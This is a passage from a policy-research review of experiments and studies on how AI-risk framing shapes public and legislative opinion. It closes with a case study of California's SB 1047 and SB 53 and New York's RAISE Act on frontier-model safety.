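In 2024, the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, which they report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

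Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. After the first experiment, the researchers realized this question combined two things, so they added separate questions about how likely each harm was in the next ten years and how large its impact would be.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. A negative number would mean that the headlines distracted people from present harms.

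| Rating of present harms | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will seem to show an effect by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the first number in the table is clearly different from zero. It is evidence against the distraction claim, because people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing present harms.

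The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The June experiment found no fall, and it should count for more because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one of each kind. But it included no Britons, so a distraction effect in Britain remains possible.

In June, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. They also gave the two about the same score for impact, so perhaps many of them were not picturing the end of humanity.

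These results are good evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction make the public care less about discrimination or job losses. They are weak evidence about legislators or newspapers, because they measure concern rather than how people divide limited time or space. A participant can rate every harm nine out of ten, but a Senate committee with time for one hearing has to choose between hiring software and rogue AI, and an editor has only one front page. A senator could be as worried about discrimination after meeting Altman as before and still spend the rest of the year on a bill about frontier models.

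Being asked about present harms in the survey also reminded people of them. Someone who reads only about extinction may never think about hiring software unless asked. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A researcher could test the claim about news by counting stories on AI discrimination before and after May 2023, and the claim about legislators by counting committee hearings. Some researchers have also run experiments directly on officials.

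### Which harms make people want to act

Campaigners care more about whether a message gets people to act than whether it worries them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested whether messages about AI get people to act. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say openly that they want to mobilize the public to demand regulation. They believe AI could cause human extinction and want to find the best way to build support for preventing it.

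An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. The aim was to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six topics.

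The order of the weaker themes is uncertain, because one unpopular message can greatly lower the score of a theme that has only three. Mental health did poorly largely because of the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People chose the other mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst. The result for children is more certain, since all three messages did well.

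This method ranks messages against each other. Because everyone in the experiment saw a message, it cannot show whether the top-ranked one would make anyone act who would not have acted anyway. The researchers' focus groups give reason to doubt that it would, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

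Trippenbach and colleagues also report that in polls, around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57 percent were concerned about jobs and 60 percent about relationships. About as many people seem to worry about catastrophe as about jobs, but they seem to find catastrophe a weaker reason to call their representative.

This suggests that talk of catastrophe could also suit a company because a warning that alarms people without moving them to act causes it less trouble than a campaign by angry parents. The researchers do not accuse companies of choosing the message for this reason. They want campaigners to start with everyday harms and use them to win safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign might produce only age limits on chatbots.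 It could also fail if Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, are right that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people.

### Choosing between safety and innovation

The messages about jobs and children did not ask anyone to give anything up, but the industry's case against regulation is that it has a cost. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using a method called a conjoint experiment. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, such as this one:

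| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 may want safety, distrust technology firms or prefer national rules, and a single choice does not show which. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, and a computer mixed the features at random, so over thousands of choices the proposals for safety had the same mix of other features as the proposals for innovation. If people picked the safety proposals more often, the purpose must be the reason.

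People favored safety by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56 percent to 44. This understates their preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 percent of pairs. The figures imply that when the purposes differed, people chose safety about 60 percent of the time. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large.

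The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China the result pointed the same way but could be due to chance. Left-wing and right-wing respondents made similar choices. People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety less strongly than others, and many legislators and most of their advisers belong to that group.

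Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and industry leadership, does not match what Americans want. But their result depends partly on how the goals were labeled. "People's safety" is hard to oppose, while it is unclear who gains from "technological innovation." The researchers tried to correct for this by first describing AI's benefits and risks at similar length. In practice, though, a company would promise voters specific benefits, such as a cancer drug or a job at the new data center. The experiment shows which goal people prefer when they see both, but does not test whether an argument for innovation can change their minds.

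### Tests of the industry's own arguments

Few randomized experiments have tested whether the industry's main arguments make people less willing to regulate AI. Most of the evidence comes from studies of related questions or from polls.

An early experiment on rivalry with China measured support for military spending and cooperation, not regulation. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) gave some Americans a short article saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. It changed their opinions little. An article in which Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war had more effect. It reduced agreement with more military investment in AI by 27 percent. But a similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking, with an appeal to common humanity, had no clear effect. Everyone in the experiment, including the control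 group, had already read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning, which may explain why the article about staying ahead had little effect.

Change Research, a polling firm, put the trade-off more directly to 2,702 registered voters in a survey reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). A majority wanted stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the American lead. Most voters in the firm's 2025 survey also wanted to keep that lead. The majority rejected the industry's position even though the question was based on the industry's premise that rules would help China.

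The China argument may still reduce support for stricter rules. Suppose 70 percent of voters would support them when the question doesn't mention China, and 55 percent when it does. A majority would still support them, but the argument would have changed the minds of 15 percent of voters, enough to decide a close vote. To measure this effect, a pollster would have to leave China out of the question for half the sample.

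Polls on the patchwork argument get different results depending on what they ask. TechNet's *New Poll 76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* presents the trade association's June 2025 survey, which asked about a patchwork of state laws and about China winning the AI race. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* presents a survey for Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online. In that survey, 59 percent opposed stopping states from regulating AI for ten years, and 81 percent agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." Each result supported its sponsor's position, but the two polls are not an experiment on framing, because they asked about different policies. A voter can consistently want one national standard and oppose a ban on state laws that puts nothing in their place.

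*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, comes closest to a real debate about innovation. In it, 1,202 adults considered a rule that AI programs must pass a test before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents read five arguments for the rule and five against it. Sixty percent found it convincing that so much caution would hurt innovation, but 83 percent found it convincing that the government should prevent harm in advance, as it does with new drugs. In the end, 79 percent favored the rule. At least 39 percent must therefore have found the innovation argument convincing and supported the rule anyway.

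The most convincing argument against the rule was that federal bureaucrats could insert their own biases into the tests. It convinced 69 percent, more than any argument about innovation. The Program for Public Consultation also asked about a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire without human control. Majorities were receptive to arguments against the treaty, including that it could give America's enemies an advantage, but 74 percent still supported it.

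Because all respondents read both sides, the survey cannot measure how far any single argument moved them. But it suggests that the innovation argument is weak once people hear a reply, much as Chong and Druckman's work on competing frames would predict. Few randomized experiments set AI frames against each other in this way.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomized their messages and asked about regulation. Some of their 2,142 American participants read that AI saves energy, others read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries, and a control group read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favorable message raised ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 21 points, and the unfavorable one lowered them by 29.

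Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It was 42 in the control group, fell by 4 points after the favorable message and rose by 5 after the unfavorable one. The fall could be due to chance, though the abstract by Brodeur and colleagues doesn't say so. The rise is statistically significant only because the researchers tested for a change only in the direction they had predicted. It would narrowly miss significance under the more common test, which allows for a change in either direction.

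In this experiment, the favorable message raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, a much larger effect than it had on support for a rule. The message had described energy savings in buildings, so it was almost an argument for that subsidy.

None of these studies tests the promise in the industry's data center advertisements that AI brings jobs, or shows whether fear of losing a job makes people want a particular law. The ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues is the closest evidence on that fear, but it measures only what people find compelling.

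Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption. They showed people quotations without naming the speakers. Thirty-five percent agreed with David Sacks, then a White House adviser, that America must help its companies win by removing red tape, and 21 percent disagreed. Forty-four percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works "against the working man". The quotations differ in tone and subject as well as in frame, so it is hard to tell which of these differences affected the answers.

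Toscano and Stone also ran a randomized experiment on candidates. They told each respondent that a Democrat or a Republican held one of three positions on AI, and asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to support the candidate. Supporting company liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties with their own voters. Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral toward candidates who supported limiting state regulation, but many in Michigan and Louisiana were less likely to support them. The experiment shows that a candidate can lose support by taking the industry's position, but not whether describing that position better would win the support back.

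### From a survey answer to a law

In most of these experiments, people saw a message once, for a few minutes, and answered questions about it in the same survey. A real campaign repeats its message for months while its opponents reply. Repetition could make the effect larger than in the experiments, and the replies could make it smaller.

The effect of a single message often fades within days or weeks. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, so the extra fear of catastrophe they measured may have faded within days. But a 2018 study found that newspaper opinion articles had long-lasting effects, and Zhang and Dafoe cited it when they suggested testing such articles next.

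Survey respondents also don't have to act on their answers. The people who picked the most compelling message about jobs did not have to call anyone. Some respondents barely read the questions. About 39 percent of respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey failed a demanding attention check, though this did not matter much, since those who passed had slightly stronger preferences than the whole sample.

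The link between opinion and law is even weaker. In a February and March 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Congress had passed no significant AI law in the year before the survey.

One explanation is that people wanted regulation but gave it low priority. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Jason Barabas, who found that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues that the public ranks low. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. A company does not have to persuade voters on such an issue, as long as they continue to care more about other issues.

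The exit poll from the midterms suggested that this may be changing. Opinion already matters most in local ballot measures on data centers, because voters decide those themselves.

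## Experiments and statistical studies of legislators

Legislators write nearly all other AI laws. They are harder to study than the public because there are few of them, they have little time for surveys, and their aides often handle their email. The most direct test of how legislators respond to AI frames took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

### Six emails to state legislators

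Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly sent each office one of six emails. The emails contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about AI's economic and geopolitical importance and one about its social and ethical effects. For example, one story described growing competition between the United States and China, and another described how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of facial recognition software.

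The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if anyone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 percent. (Schiff and Schiff's summary for the London School of Economics gives 30 percent for stories.) Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked as well as expert information. Among legislators of both parties, the ethical frame did as well as the economic one.

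The abstract and the summary give only relative increases, which can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 5 percent of the control offices engaged, a 34 percent increase would bring that to 6.7 percent, or 17 more offices in every thousand. If 20 percent engaged, the same increase would mean 68 more in every thousand.

Several steps also separate a click from a vote. An aide may have clicked, and the legislator would still have to read the material, agree with it, find or write a bill, and get it through a committee. A click also doesn't show the reader's position, since a legislator who thinks fears of facial recognition are exaggerated might open the story about Williams to prepare a reply. The experiment therefore measures attention, the first step in agenda-setting, and provides little evidence about persuasion.

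The email experiment is still useful evidence about what legislators pay attention to. Much industry lobbying is based on the assumption that they care most about growth and rivalry with China, yet the emails about ethics attracted just as much interest. The two versions contained different facts, so the experiment didn't test framing in the strict sense. The emails also came from a nonpartisan think tank, and an office might treat one from OpenAI differently.

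Offices in states that had not yet passed an AI law were more likely to engage. Most states have passed one since, so the same emails might attract less interest now. Economic arguments also don't always appeal equally to both parties. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) found that adding local economic data to emails about child maltreatment made Democratic legislators more likely to open them, but had no such effect on Republicans.

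A better test would follow what legislators do about real bills. The political scientist Adam Zelizer described such a test to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. While working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of the briefings, chosen at random. He could then compare legislators' positions on the bills he had briefed them on with their positions on the others. A researcher could test the patchwork argument the same way if a legislature agreed.

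### A story that put legislators off

A story can attract a legislator's attention and still hurt the cause. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports a late 2019 experiment that randomly divided 623 state legislators into four groups to test messages in favor of state spending on childcare. One group read arguments for the spending and a story about a Denver couple struggling to find affordable care for their two children. Another read only the arguments, a third read the arguments and a shortened story, and the control group read nothing.

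Legislators who read the full story said they were less willing than those who read nothing to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask an aide for a brief. The difference was 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. They also agreed more with arguments against the policies, by 0.42 points. Their support for the policies was 0.27 points lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The story weakened belief in the arguments for the policies more among Republicans than among Democrats.

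The fall in willingness was barely statistically significant, and Winett and colleagues compared several messages on several outcomes, so the result may not replicate. But the same messages had increased support among the general public that autumn, so experiments on citizens may be a poor guide to how legislators will react.

Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators had already debated childcare and had voting records to defend. Legislators also use stories themselves to win arguments, which may make them more skeptical readers. Liberals' support could not rise much because it already averaged above six out of seven.

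These findings are compatible with Schiff and Schiff's, because one team measured clicks and the other opinions. The issues also differed. Republicans supported the childcare policies almost three points less than Democrats did, whereas few legislators had taken a position on AI by 2021. If party conflict made the childcare story backfire, stories about AI could become less persuasive as the parties take sides on AI.

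### How AI became a party issue

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 to study when the parties began to take sides on AI. Given two statements to choose from, 73 percent said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The rest said that the benefits were tremendous and the risks would not be too hard to address. The parties differed little on this question, but they disagreed about remedies. Among Democrats, 67 percent chose formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans also thought it much more important to listen to private companies than Democrats did.

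These percentages are rough. Only about 2 percent of the offices responded, including about 43 Democratic ones, and none were in California or Texas.

Jacobson and colleagues also read the hearing testimony and debates behind four state laws. Idaho's 2019 law comes closest to showing that a frame changed a law's text. It covers software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that such software was free of bias, and the bill's supporters warned of racial discrimination. One opponent denied that the software was racially biased. A lawyer representing the state's criminal defense attorneys said that the existing bail system was already unfair, while bias in algorithms was "a theoretical potential problem."

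Representative Chaney, the bill's Republican sponsor, then emphasized transparency more, saying that people at least needed to see inside "the black box." Legislators removed the requirement to prove that the software was free of bias but kept the requirement to give the public access to information about it. The bill passed unanimously.

This case does well on three of the four tests of influence. The new emphasis came before the amendment, the final duty matched that emphasis, and legislators had heard a rival frame. The case does less well on the fourth test because there are other explanations. Some legislators doubted that anybody could prove software free of bias, an objection that applies however supporters describe the duty. The bail insurance industry, which AI threatened, may well have influenced the law too. The head of the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurance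 companies, helped to draft and amend the bill. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so they had a reason to want restrictions on the software.

In the other cases, bills about discrimination tended to divide the parties. An Illinois bill requiring employers to tell applicants about AI in video interviews won support from both parties in 2019. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, but its 2022 law on facial recognition in schools and policing had some Republican support.

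Jacobson and colleagues describe a tactic they call "subsystem shopping," in which campaigners choose the established policy area where an AI bill will meet the least resistance. Colorado's facial recognition bill, for example, was partly about education, which may have made it look less like another fight about policing.

The effect of the frame is hard to isolate, however, because these bills differed in other ways. Ten insurance associations testified against Colorado's insurance bill or asked for major changes. Only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill, while six academics supported it. The insurance bill also regulated private companies, while the facial recognition bill regulated public agencies. All four bills in the study became law, so it can't show whether framing ever caused a bill to fail.

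Votes on state AI bills also show a party divide. In a study that began with 181 bills, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi and colleagues found that Democrats were more likely to support those that protect consumers. Parinandi told the Niskanen Center that the study was already dated because it ended in 2022. The case studies end in the same year. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against preemption, which showed that AI had still not become a simple party issue.

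Local officials also changed their views after ChatGPT appeared. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in each of two years.

| Officials who said the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

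ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is an obvious explanation for the increase, but the industry's warnings may also have contributed. The second survey ran in May and June 2023, when Altman was asking the Senate to introduce licensing and AI executives were signing the statement on extinction. The survey can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the warnings, and it is now more than three years old.

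The officials' answers about particular harms and policies may be more lasting. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected similar harms from AI (the problem, in Entman's terms) but disagreed about what to do (the remedy). If legislators are similar, an advertisement that makes a Republican more worried about AI will not necessarily make her vote to regulate it. More than half of the officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which could make them rely more on whoever offers to explain it.

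### Does Congress follow the public?

Companies may also try to influence legislators by changing what the public talks about. This works only if legislators follow the public. To look for signs that they do, Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019.

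Schiff compiled keywords for three frames, which he called innovation, ethics and competition. The competition frame was mostly about China. A tweet counted as using a frame if it contained at least one of that frame's keywords, so it could count for more than one. This method can sort millions of tweets, but a keyword does not show what the writer thinks. A senator who mocks worries about bias may use the same word as one who shares them. The method is even cruder for long articles, because they are likely to contain a keyword somewhere. About 90 percent of the *Times* articles counted as using the innovation frame.

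He then counted the tweets and articles for each week and compared the counts in two ways. First, he compared the public's tweets with Congress's in the same week. The table shows how many more tweets Congress sent when the public's tweets rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly count usually varies. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real relationship.

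| Frame | Extra tweets from Congress that week | Change from the usual number | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets about AI | 1.49 | +22% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 0.46 | +20% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 0.26 | +13% | 15% |
| Competition | 0.03 | +4% | 73% |

A comparison within one week cannot show who spoke first. Schiff's second method, called vector autoregression, uses earlier weeks to predict later ones. In simplified form, the equation for Congress is:

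Congress's tweets this week = a constant + *a* × Congress's tweets in the past two weeks + *b* × the public's tweets in the past two weeks + *c* × *Times* articles in the past two weeks + an error

The full model gives each past week its own weight and has similar equations for the public and the *Times*. If *b* is zero, the public's earlier tweets do not help predict Congress's attention to AI once the model accounts for Congress's own past attention and the news. Schiff found that they did help, explaining 9 or 10 percent of the variation, while Congress's tweets did not help predict the public's. When he repeated the analysis for each frame, only the public's tweets about innovation seemed to influence Congress.

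Schiff suggests that members of Congress may listen only to messages they already like, or that the public may be more interested in innovation than in AI's risks. But people who tweet with the hashtag #AI are not typical of the public. Nineteen percent of their tweets used the innovation frame, and 5 percent used the ethics frame. With so few tweets from Congress each week, the study could also have missed a modest effect for ethics. Its estimate for ethics is above zero, though smaller and less certain than the estimate for innovation.

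Over three years, the share of AI tweets that used the ethics frame rose from almost nothing to about half among members of Congress, but only from about 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent among the public. Academics, campaigners or companies may have influenced members of Congress, but Schiff did not track these groups separately, so the study can't show whether the industry led the discussion.

The public may discuss AI before legislators do without influencing them. Suppose a company releases an impressive AI system, enthusiasts tweet about it the same day, and a senator's office tweets about it the next week. The model would show the public influencing the senator, although both were reacting to the release. The cause can even come after the tweets, as when people tweet about a hearing that Congress has scheduled for the following week. Including the *Times* in the model helps account for a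 shared cause like the release, but only if the newspaper covered it. Schiff warns that his models do not explicitly account for focusing events or elections.

His results do not necessarily conflict with the email experiment, in which ethics attracted as much interest as economics. The emails offered information to state legislators, while the tweets show what members of Congress chose to say in public. Both projects grew out of the research in his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff 2022), so they are not fully independent evidence even where they agree.

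Research on other issues suggests that legislators respond more to some members of the public than to others. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's research center CSMaP, reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans in their own states have more influence than other constituents. The study behind it, *Bottom Up?*, used more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021. By this account, a company would gain more by persuading active party members than by persuading people who rarely think about politics.

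### Looking for companies' words in bills

The text of a bill may show that legislators copied a company's proposal. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with two model bills, which are texts that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. One came from Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing employees, and the other from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which campaigns against discrimination.

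Far fewer bills resembled Workday's model legislation in 2025 than in 2024. A handful each year resembled the Lawyers' Committee's model legislation, including the AI Civil Rights Act, which was introduced in Congress in 2024 and was very similar to it. So campaigners for regulation supply legal text too. The American Civil Liberties Union, which published the research with Brown University, also campaigns for regulation.

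The decline may not mean that Workday lost influence. The 2025 data stop in mid-April, although many state legislatures introduce most of their bills early in the year. Workday may also have changed its proposal, or legislators may have reworded it.

Similar wording is good evidence that a bill's authors used a particular text or a copy of it, but not that the text changed their minds. A legislator may use a company's draft just to save time, or get the wording from another legislator. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private group called "Frontier AI Legislators," in which Democrats from several states share and adapt bill language. They also compare notes on industry lobbying, so some members may first hear a company's argument from a colleague warning them to expect it.

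The biggest limitation of comparing texts is that it can reveal only what legislators copied. If a lobbyist persuades a committee to delete a duty from a bill, there are no matching words to find. Researchers would have to compare successive drafts to find the deletion, and then look for evidence of who asked for it.

The number of AI bills also doesn't show how much regulation legislators want. In a research note, Roney used an AI model to classify 3,124 state AI bills and found that about 62 percent were regulatory. One in four only set up a task force or called for a study or report.

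## Case study: laws on the most advanced models in California and New York

California and New York both have laws based on the idea that a company developing a frontier model should plan how to stop it from causing a catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, first put the idea into SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. In New York, Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew millions of dollars in AI industry spending, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. By then, the focus had mostly shifted from requiring companies to prevent catastrophes to requiring them to disclose how they try to do so.

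### What each version covered

All the bills identify a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For SB 1047, the table uses the text that reached Newsom, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). For SB 53, it uses the enacted law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The RAISE Act has two columns because Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would amend it.

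| | SB 1047, as passed (2024) | SB 53, as signed (2025) | RAISE Act, as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act, with Hochul's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | Over $500 million a year for most duties | None | Over $500 million a year |
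| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | As in SB 53 |
| Main duties | Test models, take reasonable care, be able to shut models down, hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model | Write a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
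| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047's penalties would have risen with the cost of the computing used to train a model. If that computing cost $1 billion, California could have sought $100 million for a first violation that hurt someone or threatened public safety. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework.

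Some of SB 53's rules also apply to companies below its revenue threshold if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, and they must not retaliate against whistleblowers.

### Start-ups, open models and prison

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would severely damage California's tech industry. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and a letter from the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders said that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters. Some of the opponents' more specific claims can be checked against the bill's text.

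Wiener said that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 that this would not protect start-ups, because several it had funded had raised well over $100 million. But the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, not the money a company had raised. The firm also pointed out that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But the bill applied that lower threshold only to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, and Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained the firm's examples from scratch.

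Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would cover more start-ups as computing improved, just as 1990s export rules on supercomputers would cover today's phones. This is a good argument against a threshold based only on the number of computing operations, but a weaker one against a threshold that also requires $100 million in spending, because falling prices would let a start-up do more computing without spending that much.

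The objection about open models was stronger. Someone who downloads an open model can retrain it, perhaps to remove its safeguards. SB 1047 required the original developer to test for such changes and to take reasonable care that altered copies did not pose an unreasonable risk of mass harm. A developer such as Meta cannot control copies on other people's computers, so it might have stopped releasing its most capable models. Read literally, the bill's definition of an altered copy excludes those fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which may have been a drafting mistake. The "kill switch" requirement, which opponents also objected to, applied in the final text only to copies the developer controlled.

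The final bill applied to fewer of the people who modify open models. Andreessen Horowitz had warned that the law would apply to anyone who changed a covered model "in any way." TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that a later amendment excluded researchers who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

The claim about criminal liability had some basis at first. Developers would have had to certify facts about their models' risks under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly lied could have committed a crime. That is very different from prosecuting a founder because a customer misused a model. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that perjury had to be willful but feared that executives might face charges for omitting an unlikely danger. In mid-August, according to Fortune (2024), Wiener replaced the criminal penalty with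 a civil one, so later warnings of prison were wrong.

The bill's supporters also simplified what it did. Wiener told a hearing that developers would not "have to get permission from the government" to release models, according to a CalMatters transcript. The bill did not require the government to approve releases, but it banned those that posed an unreasonable risk and let the attorney general ask a court to block a release before anybody was hurt.

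In their long letters, Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). It would have been hard to argue publicly that employees should not report dangers.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on July 23 that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators made a long list of changes. It thought the state knew too little to judge safety plans before anything had gone wrong. It wanted the law to require companies to publish a plan and be honest about it, but to let them decide what the plan said. It also thought a company should share the liability if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, even if somebody else had misused the model.

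Anthropic called this liability the core of its proposal. It argued that an AI developer, unlike a laptop maker, can train its product to refuse to help a terrorist.

Wiener accepted many of the changes. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company said it was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter dated the same day, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. The table shows what happened to six of Anthropic's requests in both California bills.

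| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the new state agency | Partly: a board inside an existing agency | Yes |
| Let companies decide what their safety plans say | Partly | Yes, on a list of required topics |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | No | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers who are employees, but not contractors | No | Yes, but only employees who work on serious risks |
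| Drop checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing | No | Yes |
| Count a company's safety plan when judging its liability for a catastrophe | Yes | No |

SB 53 contains more of what Anthropic's letter asked for than the bill the letter addressed, but this doesn't prove that the letter was the reason. Others had objected to the new agency, and the EU's AI Act already used a 15-day deadline for many incidents. SB 53 is also lighter than Anthropic's own proposal and omits the liability that Anthropic considered most important, which suggests that other opponents also had influence.

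### Newsom's veto

Newsom had to choose between a legislature that had passed SB 1047 and an industry that mostly opposed it. Some members of Congress from his own party also opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote on August 19 that there were "still substantial problems" with it after the amendments.

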